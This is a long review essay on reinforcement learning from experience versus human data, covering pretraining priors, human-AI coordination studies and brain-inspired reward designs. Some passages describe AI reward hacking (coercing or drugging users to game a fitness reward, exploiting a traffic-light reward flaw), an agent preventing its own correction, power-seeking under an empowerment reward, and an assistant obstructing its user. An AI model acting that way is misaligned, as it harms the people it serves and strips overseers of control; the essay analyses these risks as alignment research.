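David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, want agents to get most of their data from their own actions. Their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that no one has found yet. An agent's own experience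 has neither limit, since it gets richer as the agent gets better.

Human thinking also contains errors. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thoughts of people 300 years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by testing their ideas against the world. A system that can't test its ideas this way, they argue, will become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe, however sophisticated it is.

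Silver and Sutton extend the argument from data to rewards. In RLHF, a person usually judges an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. They call this prejudgement, and say it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance because the agent can't learn a strategy whose merits the judge doesn't recognise. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For example, an agent that writes a cake recipe gets a grounded reward from a person who tastes the cake, but not from an expert who only reads the recipe. Heart rates, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels could also be used as grounded rewards.

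Human data limits how well an agent can perform if it only imitates, as the Go network trained on amateur games shows. It is much less clear that human data limits an agent that starts from it and then trains on a reward. AlphaGo Master started that way and never lost a game in its series against top professionals. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, it also built on a pretrained language model. Experience supplied 99.9% of the proofs. This supports moving beyond human data after using it, but it is not evidence that AlphaProof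 would have done as well without any.

Human judges don't always limit an agent to what humans can do, either, because many results are easier to recognise than to produce. A spectator, for example, can see who won a race without being able to run it. Silver and Sutton's objection applies best to ideas that look bad until someone tries them.

Gathering experience outside games and mathematics also takes time and money, and mistakes can do damage. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad and Kyle Cranmer. Åarrestad said that an RL agent could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider, but one error might send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Cranmer said that RL works well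 where experiments are fast and nearly free, and that even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money. Silver agreed that RL belongs in areas where an agent can learn from small mistakes before it makes large ones. Human data are attractive for this reason, since they record mistakes that people have already made.

A different problem, according to The Decoder, is that RL has generalised poorly beyond tasks with clear right and wrong answers. Models trained to reason are far better at maths than their predecessors, but not necessarily at creative work or factual knowledge. Silver and Sutton partly agree. They write that earlier RL agents never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards, and that human data gave language models the breadth those agents lacked.

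Silver and Sutton propose getting both through a reward function that a user can steer. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output the reward as a single number. For someone who asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would say how satisfied they were, and that feedback would adjust how the network weighs these signals. They suggest that over time this could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm, though they say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

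This is a learned reward because, although the measurements come from the world, a network has to infer from a person's reactions which ones matter and how much. An agent could raise someone's step count and sleep while making them miserable, and only the feedback would show it. Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore changes the problem that Cannell and Christiano discussed but doesn't remove it. People would judge outcomes instead of demonstrating behaviour, and the agent would need fewer of their judgements because grounded signals would guide most of its learning between them.

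Silver and Sutton are both trying to build such agents. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). The company's plan goes further than the essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), written for Sequoia, an investment firm with a stake in the company, describes an agent that will learn everything from the consequences of its own actions: "No pre-training. No imitation." Three of the new cofounders Kahn lists worked on AlphaStar, so they know better than most how badly RL can do without human data. Sutton has founded a company to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

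These companies are betting on the idea, but so far they provide no evidence for it. The Decoder notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a lot of progress from language models. As of late 2026, every competitive general-purpose system is a hybrid, pretrained on human data and then trained with a great deal of RL. The systems that used no human data have all been specialized.

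### Is a pretrained network the "human-like model" of 2015?

Christiano doubted that a system burdened with Cannell's detailed models of human-like brains could keep up with agents built more directly. But the strongest agents built so far include a network pretrained on human text, which is in some ways a very detailed model of people. Cannell's human-like prior therefore seems to have been an advantage.

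But developers got this prior by training a network on data, without reverse engineering anything or making assumptions about the size of the cortex or the layout of the brain. Cannell also wanted a model of people for a different purpose, to extract their reward function. A pretrained network, like Centaur, has no separate reward function to extract. When developers train it with a verifier, they keep the whole network as a starting policy and supply the goal from outside.

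The network can still affect the goal through the penalty for moving away from its starting point, which AlphaStar used and which many developers of language models use too. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the pretrained network gives answer y, π(y) the probability after RL, and r(y) the verifier's reward. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) + β log π₀(y) − β log π(y)

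The last term rewards variety. The middle term rewards the agent for writing what the pretrained network would be likely to write, which is a milder form of Christiano's reward for matching what a human would have done. The middle term does little harm here because the agent also receives the verifier's reward, which can outweigh it.

The policy that maximises this total is known exactly. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

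π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time would then be right about 60% of the time. Two correct answers keep the same relative probability as before, so the model still writes like a human where the verifier gives answers the same score. People often want this, and the RLVR models that rewrote whole programs to fix one bug had lost some of that human style.

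The same formula shows the prior's limits. If people commonly make a mistake the verifier doesn't catch, the trained model will go on making it about as often as before. An answer the pretrained network would never give has zero probability, and no reward can raise it. The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real training has to find good answers by sampling, so very unlikely ones are also out of reach in practice.

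Pretrained networks can also help provide the reward. Christiano's idea is to train an agent on predictions of how people would judge its results. This requires a good predictor of people, which pretraining produces. Language models that grade answers against a rubric do something close to this, as did the large critics that matched a verifier at multiplication. Both draw on broad knowledge of how people judge things, including cases where people judge badly.

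## Which approach does better when people are part of the task?

A model of people can also help an agent choose its actions. A Go program strong enough to beat its own copies will usually beat a person too, whatever that person's habits are. But an agent that drives or helps in a kitchen gets a good result only if its actions fit with what other people do. Training it on the right reward may not be enough, because the result also depends on partners it has never met.

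### Why self-play can fail with a partner

Suppose two cooks carry soup through a narrow corridor that circles a counter. If they go the same way around, they deliver a soup and each get a reward of 1. If they go opposite ways, they block each other and get 0.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

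An agent that practises with a copy of itself will soon settle on the same direction as its copy. Either direction gives a perfect score, so chance decides which one they choose. If they choose clockwise, but people go anticlockwise 80% of the time, the agent will average 0.2 with people. More self-play won't help, because the agent already scores 1 with its copy. An agent trained with a model of people would go anticlockwise and average 0.8. An agent that waited for its partner's first step and followed it could get close to 1.

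Human mistakes also matter more in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it aims for an outcome worth 8 points, which both players have to choose. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

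Agents that train together can also invent signals that no outsider would understand. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints about their cards, one set of agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks earn a shared 20 points each time they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the recordings, then trained an RL agent with this imitator as its partner, using the score as the reward. A second imitator, trained on the other half, stood in for a person in the tests.

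Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play agent had learned to use only one of them. It stood waiting for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other.

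With real people, the difference was smaller. Each of 60 players worked with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, it and its human partners outscored pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues think the difference shrank because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which their simulated person could not do. They left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which the player did not try to cooperate. With those games included, the lead over plain self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

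A poor model of human behaviour can hurt performance. When the researchers gave the imitator to a planning program rather than to an RL agent, the program and its test partner often got stuck in loops and earned little or no reward.

It was also unclear why the human model helped. The agent might have learned how people play, or the imitator's erratic behaviour might have prepared it for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues found strong support for it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could settle on different conventions, and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a final agent to score as highly as possible with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learned,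 so the final agent had to do all the adapting. They called this method Fictitious Co-Play.

In their study, 114 people played 20 one-minute games each, with partners trained by several methods. Averaged over the five kitchens, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner, though its lead over the human-model agent was only just significant. Tests with a simulated person suggest which kind of variety mattered most:

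| Practice partners | Soups delivered per game |
|---|---|
| 32 agents, each at three levels of skill | 10.6 |
| 32 agents, fully trained only | 4.7 |
| 4 agents, each at three levels of skill | 8.4 |
| 128 agents, each at three levels of skill | 10.8 |

Training with four partners of mixed skill prepared an agent better than training with 32 experts. An agent that has worked with beginners has learned what to do when its partner stands still or gets in the way.

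The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the human model, which was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, although Strouse and colleagues report that it played about as well as the earlier one. A better model might have closed some of the gap. Later work also got good results by varying the partners an agent trains with. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 study with 25 people, players in a ring-shaped kitchen scored higher with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions than with an expert human.

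Practice partners can differ in skill and still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores this and adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. The paper proposes adding practice partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score. Someone then has to guess which preferences people are likely to have, so the training again depends on some knowledge of people.

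### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move simultaneously and compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the attack, so allies need to settle on the same plan. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to show their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of the points each.

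Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from random weights. In a purely competitive two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, averaged only 11%.

One SearchBot among six DORAs did even worse, at 1.1%, so DORA was not simply a weak player. When two DORAs were trained from different random starting points, one copy of either among six copies of the other also did badly, averaging between 3% and 8%. Apparently, each training run had produced its own conventions that outside agents could not follow, as with the cooks in the corridor.

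Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a planning method, piKL, that keeps an agent closer to the conventions people use. It assumes that each player wants a high score but pays a penalty for departing from τ, the policy of a network that imitates people. As in the earlier formula for a language model trained with such a penalty, a player then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

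τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose people make a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move is worth 5 percentage points more. With λ = 0.1, the player makes the bold move about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so 94% of the time. Each player's best move depends on everyone else's, so piKL repeats the calculation for all players until their choices are consistent.

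In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus through self-play with an extended version of piKL. Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using a range of λ, including values that keep them close to human habits. It chooses its own moves with a very small λ, so it can expect others to play like humans without being confined to playing that way itself.

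The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The last column of the table comes from separate games against a mixture of other agents.

| Agent | Role of human data in training | Average with people | Average with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 28% |
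| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but weaker for some simulated players | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Practice against imitators of people | 23% | 18% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | Not entered | 15% |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The tournament averages have standard errors of three or four points, so they don't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. BRBot learned to do well against imitators, so its training resembles Carroll and colleagues' method.

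DNVI started from human games and then trained by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. It did only two points better than DORA, which started without human games. When Bakhtin and colleagues tracked DNVI during training, its moves became steadily less like those of people. That matters a great deal in Diplomacy, because the agent needs allies who understand its moves. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, but in Go it did not matter how far self-play took it from human habits.

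The full game of Diplomacy adds private negotiation before every turn. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, an agent that uses piKL to predict what each player will do, given the conversation so far. It then chooses a plan, and a language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games writes messages to match. Over 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Pure self-play could hardly have produced such an agent, because nothing in it would lead two copies of an agent to negotiate in English.

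The rules of Diplomacy and Overcooked supply the score, so none of these agents had to infer a goal. They used human data to predict the other players.

### Driving

Drivers also depend on each other's conventions, for example when they merge, but self-play without human data has achieved more in driving than in Diplomacy. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced GigaFlow, which trained a single policy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated travel. The policy learned without any human recordings and beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks.

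According to *SPACeR* (2025), the main worry about training a policy only to maximise reward is that it may drive in ways people don't expect, and so fail to coordinate with them safely. To address this, Human-Regularized PPO (2024) uses a small set of human recordings to keep self-play close to human driving. *SPACeR* gets a similar effect by rewarding behaviour that is likely under a large model of human traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an imitation penalty ties the agent to recorded behaviour, whereas self-play could otherwise explore beyond it.

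*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures how much recordings help when the agent has few maps to practise on. The table gives results from one of the paper's two test settings.

| Training maps | Human driving data | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.312 | 46.2% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.425 | 34.6% |
| 10 | 3 hours | 0.361 | 39.6% |
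| 100 | None | 0.598 | 29.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.722 | 18.0% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 0.658 | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.868 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | None | 0.891 | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | None | 0.908 | 4.9% |

Both half an hour and more than three hours of human driving clearly helped agents trained on 10 or 100 maps. But an agent trained on 1,000 maps with no human data did much better than any agent trained on 100. Where a developer can easily generate more maps, doing so seems to be a better way to reduce collisions than adding human recordings. The other reason to use recordings is that a low collision rate does not guarantee that the driving looks normal to other people.

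Scale may also explain why others have found GigaFlow hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers eventually want to deploy them. These policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions, but they fell short of GigaFlow's results on two of the benchmarks it had used. They ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The last fault is to be expected from self-play, since a car that has only met copies of itself has learned only when those copies give way.

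Self-play can also help a system that drives from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a camera-based student drives among copies of itself and learns what its teacher, a GigaFlow policy, would do in each situation the student reaches. On HUGSIM, a driving benchmark, the student scored 14.6 points higher than behavioural cloning. In one example, the cloned policy failed to slow down for a braking car ahead because its training data contained few such moments.

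Driving probably suits self-play better than Diplomacy does because traffic law fixes many of the conventions. A designer can put lanes, signals and right of way into the map and the reward, so agents from separate training runs don't develop different conventions for them. A cautious driver can also avoid most collisions without knowing exactly what the other driver intends. The simulations are still simpler than real streets. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars. *SHRED* instead trains each type of road user with its own way of moving, rewards and goals, also without human demonstrations.

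### Assistance games

An agent that helps someone often doesn't know what that person is trying to achieve. An assistance game is a formal model of this situation. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H the person's action, a_R the assistant's action and θ a description of the goal, which only the person knows. Unlike the agent in Cannell's proposal, the assistant has to act while it is still working out the goal, so it can gain by waiting for more information.

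Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to a wall being brick and 40% to it being stone. Placing the right block earns 1 and placing the wrong one loses 1, so placing a brick immediately earns 0.2 on average (0.6 − 0.4). If the person is about to place a block that will show which material is right, waiting for it and then copying it earns nearly 1.

Earlier experiments on assistance games mostly had around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a world based on Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1 point.

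Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard RL algorithm that does not use a world model. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. Without the blueprint, most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then designed AssistanceZero, which separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then uses those predictions to plan, with a search like AlphaGo Zero's. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

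| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 200 |
| PPO, basic version | 0% | 203 |
| PPO, best version | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own actions and had extra training in placing correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

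They also compared several ways to simulate the person. Two models trained to pursue the goal, one of them close to Boltzmann rationality, finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A network trained to imitate people predicted their individual actions far better, but its small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes it had finished 71% of a house, while people had finished 95%. A piKL model, which adds search to the imitation network, finished 26% after three minutes and 91% after 20, and was among the models that produced the best assistants.

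When this piKL model stood in for the person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3%. Real players rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for usefulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert human 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong in the same way.

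The imitator had little to copy because the expert helper appeared in only nine recorded games. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF because they thought people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. PPO and AssistanceZero both trained on the true reward, so comparing them shows the value of predicting the goal explicitly, but not that a learned reward can replace a true one.

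AssistanceZero was also trained with information that Cannell's learner would have lacked. The simulator contained the blueprint of every house, so the network's predictions could be compared with the right answer during training. The network learned what houses usually look like and how people build them, which let it infer the plan of a new house from a few blocks.

### Which tasks call for a model of people?

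The strongest results for training without human data come from driving and from Overcooked with varied partners. In both, designers could write down the reward and easily simulate a huge amount of practice. The agent also had relatively few conventions to learn, or could learn them from the rules of the road. Under those conditions, varied training can provide much of the benefit of a model of human behaviour, without the risk that the model is wrong.

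Human models have an advantage in Diplomacy because the game has many possible conventions, and nearly matching one gains nothing. Strouse and colleagues found that 32 agents were enough for their kitchens, but they warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number. Language is an extreme case, since no practical number of self-play runs would produce English by chance. Human models also have an advantage in the Minecraft task, because the person's actions are the assistant's only evidence about the goal, and the assistant needs to know how people build to interpret them.

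These results partly address Christiano's doubt that human-like priors would help an agent compete. When people are part of the task, modelling how they behave can improve performance even if the reward is already known. But the successful models were fairly simple. They combined a network that imitates people with a search for good moves, and did not include the detailed psychological models of error that other researchers have fitted to human choices.

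An agent helping to run a company would face a hidden goal, as in the Minecraft task, and would have to negotiate, as in Diplomacy. So it would probably need a good model of people, and it would have no collection of known goals to train on.

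## Could an AI built around the brain's own reward system compete?

IRL and learning from comparisons both infer what people want from what they do or say. Designers could instead try to copy the parts of the brain that produce those wants. The resulting AI would acquire its own motives, much as a child does.

The two approaches can produce quite different goals. If a person always chooses noodles over rice, IRL would infer a reward for noodles. The brain's hunger circuits contain nothing about noodles, so an agent with a copy of them would get a reward for eating when hungry, and would prefer noodles only if it learned to from experience.

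An agent's mature goals can even oppose its reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of addictive drugs in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). These drugs trigger the brain's reward, but many people refuse to try them because they don't want to become addicted, and some people with an addiction take a medicine that blocks the reward. So copying the brain's reward system would not be enough to determine what an AI wants. Its designers would also have to get its upbringing right.

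Copying the brain's reward system avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the designers would not have to separate goals from mistakes by observing behaviour, but they would have to understand the brain. In 2015, Cannell suspected that fully developed IRL would require this anyway. Christiano worried that such detailed assumptions about the brain would handicap an AI competing with simpler agents, but Cannell came to see them as part of the fastest route to powerful AI.

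### Cannell's simulated childhood

In the 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell argued that deep learning had made most of its progress by rediscovering the brain's methods, so the most capable AI would end up brain-like whether or not anyone worried about its goals. As evidence, Cannell cited networks trained to predict images or text, whose internal activity closely matches activity in the corresponding parts of the human cortex. This match is a good reason to expect machines and brains to perceive the world in similar ways, but a weaker reason to expect them to want similar things.

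By then, Cannell regarded learning other people's values as the easy part. An agent that grows up among others has to predict them, so its world model will come to include what they want. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the agent's own reward, because the circuit that represents what others want does not exist when the agent starts to learn and could form anywhere among billions of connections.

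Cannell guesses that evolution solved the same problem through "correlation-guided proxy matching". Suppose a newly hatched bird has an innate circuit that fires at any large moving thing nearby. As the bird learns, another circuit comes to represent its mother and fires at the same moments. The brain can use this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect the innate response to it. If the first large moving thing is a person, the bird may attach itself to them instead, a failure known as imprinting. Engineers, unlike evolution, could raise one generation of agents, search their networks for the circuit that represents what others want, and build a copy of it into the next generation.

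Before the agent understands anyone else, it needs something to pursue. Cannell proposed empowerment, the reward for keeping one's options open that Cannell had suspected in 2015 of being dangerous. One can measure it as the mutual information between the agent's actions A and the situation S′ that follows:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H is uncertainty in bits. An agent that picks at random among four doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent in a locked cell has none. Skills, money and allies all raise the number, so this reward encourages an agent to learn almost anything useful. It also encourages the agent to accumulate power without limit. Cannell's agents would therefore start out selfish and switch during childhood to increasing the empowerment of others, a transition that Cannell admitted would be tricky to balance.

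Researchers would check that the switch had worked by raising the agents in simulated worlds without computers, where the agents would have no concept of a simulation and so no reason to suspect a test. In one proposed final exam, an agent that has won power over its world must choose between keeping that power and giving up its life to bring everyone else back. Cannell had not built such an agent, so the essay provides no evidence that the design can compete.

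### How innate circuits could steer a learner

Byrnes has worked on the same wiring problem in more anatomical detail. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with random connections and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, follows rules set by the genes.

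Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, explained Byrnes's theory to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. His main example was the fear of spiders:

1. An innate visual system detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. The person flinches, and the flinch brings a negative reward.
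2. A predictor in the Learning Subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to foresee the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs include the person's whole world model, with all its words and ideas.
3. The predictor finds that whatever represents spiders in the world model tends to be active before a flinch.
4. The Steering Subsystem uses the predictor's output when it sets the reward. Hearing "there's a spider on your back" can now cause fear, although evolution never encountered English.

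Shame could work in the same way. Marblestone imagined his embarrassment if a famous researcher heard him describe that researcher's theory badly on a podcast. Evolution could not have built in a response to that specific situation, but it could have built in crude signs of high status, and a predictor could learn which people and situations go with them.

On this account, the reward depends partly on what a person is thinking. In Cannell's 2015 equations, the reward R(s′) depended only on what the agent had observed. An IRL system that fits such a function to behaviour would leave out the person's thoughts. If someone alone in a room blushed at the memory of a mistake, the system might attribute the blush to something in the room.

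Nobody can yet write these rules down for an AI. In 2025, Byrnes said that nobody knew how the brain makes kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves, and that he was still working on it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes a problem that had stumped him since 2019 and offers a hypothesis about the general form of the answer. The instincts he wants to explain also include spite, so engineers would need to understand the circuits well enough to copy compassion without spite, which is harder than copying everything.

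### Does the reward system explain why people learn so quickly?

People learn from far less data than language models do. Marblestone has a "hunch" that the brain's loss functions explain why. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce. AI developers prefer simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many loss functions, for different brain areas and stages of childhood, which together would act as a curriculum. For example, an infant that finds eye contact rewarding will soon be in a position to learn from adults. If Marblestone is right, assumptions copied from the brain would make an AI cheaper to train, the opposite of what Christiano feared.

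He offers two kinds of indirect evidence. The human genome has only about three billion letters, few of which concern the brain, so it cannot contain much of what an adult knows, though it could contain a set of reward rules, which Patel compared to a thousand lines of code. Surveys of brain cells, especially in mice, have also found many more specialised types in the Steering Subsystem than in the cortex. This would make sense if genes wire up particular reactions in the Steering Subsystem and a general learning algorithm in the cortex.

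Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows whether the innate rules speed up learning. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a network on the same experience, one with a simple loss and one with brain-like losses, and count how many examples each needs. Marblestone cites no such experiment.

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to expect the simple loss to win eventually. As Cannell quotes it, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Designs based on how people think often do well at first, but general methods overtake them as computing gets cheaper. AlphaGo Zero, which beat its predecessors without learning from any human games, fits this pattern. On this view, researchers should expect a collection of reward rules copied from the hypothalamus to lose.

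Cannell draws a different conclusion from the same essay, describing the human brain as an ordinary primate brain scaled up, and therefore as an example of a simple, general method that works. That may be true of the cortex, but it is a poor description of the Steering Subsystem, which has special circuits for spiders and social status.

A better answer is that Sutton's lesson concerns how to reach a goal, and extra computing does not supply the goal. Even AlphaGo Zero got its reward from the rules of Go. The lesson is therefore a stronger argument against using brain-like losses to speed up learning than against using them as a source of motives. A team with plenty of data and computing may not need the faster learning. Marblestone allowed for this possibility when he said of evolution that perhaps "the simple algorithms can just get you anything if you do it enough".

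Mathematics is a good example of how far simple rewards can go. Marblestone expected AI trained with an automatic proof checker to search for proofs as successfully as AlphaGo searched for moves, but he left open how to reward interesting new conjectures. Brain-like loss functions could still be useful where experience is scarce and no program can check the result.

Developers who build an AI around the brain's reward system might not copy the parts that matter most for its goals. Summarising Byrnes's view, Marblestone said that a system needs far less of the Steering Subsystem to be smart than to have human-like ethics. It may need curiosity, but language models have learned language without any drive to make eye contact. A developer interested only in faster learning could copy the drives that help with it and leave out compassion.

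### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will learn mainly from its own experience. But he objects to the reward they propose, a mix of measurements adjusted by the user's feedback. If the reward for improving someone's fitness depends on steps, sleep and heart rate, an agent could increase it by forcing the person to exercise, drugging them at night, or attaching their step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also depends on how satisfied the person says they are, the agent could force them to say they are satisfied.

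In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that an agent sensitive to human distress would change course as soon as it began to cause any. Byrnes replies that adjusting the reward helps only if some of the available settings are safe. A hundred measurements allow countless settings, but he expects a capable agent to find a harmful way to maximise the reward under every one. An agent good enough at planning would also foresee the correction and prevent it, as it would any other obstacle.

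Byrnes does not expect such an agent to pick up kindness by watching people. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to queue politely, because their innate rewards make fitting in pleasant. An agent without those rewards would learn only how to get ice cream. Language models have human manners because pretraining directly teaches them to produce text like the text they observe. An agent that learns mainly from rewards would have neither source of good behaviour, so Byrnes wants to find a reward that would do for it what social instincts do for people. He thinks one probably exists, since some people are both inventive and kind.

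Competition makes it harder to build an AI around the brain's reward system, because developers can build profitable agents without it. They train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this method to work well until agents can hide their intentions. In Hubinger's terms, people are some evidence that an agent with social rewards could be competitive in performance. It would be much less competitive in training, because its developers would have to wait for a discovery in neuroscience while their rivals kept training agents.

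One reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities, in which case the safe design would not be at a disadvantage. Byrnes answered that developers could train away visible cheating with the feedback they already have, which is plausible. The dispute is about whether the failures that developers must fix to make a useful product are the same ones that would make a much more capable agent dangerous.

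### An agent that remembers its caregiver's approval

Researchers can study parts of human social learning without knowing the brain's reward rules. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, asked how a child could keep the values a parent taught once the parent is no longer there to praise or punish. Their agent's reward was

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e comes from the environment and R_s from a caregiver. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. R_i is the output of a network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it takes over when the caregiver leaves.

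The agent moved around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. A four-step trip therefore gave a total reward of 0.22 while the caregiver was there and −0.18 afterwards. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary agent, trained with PPO, soon stopped going to the square. The agent with the internal reward kept going there, and did as well as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

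The internal reward also let the agent keep learning on its own. In one test, agents trained with a single obstacle faced five. After another 6,000 episodes without a caregiver, the agent with the internal reward did significantly better than one that had stopped learning. Its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained on the caregiver's true reward, but with only ten runs of each, the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

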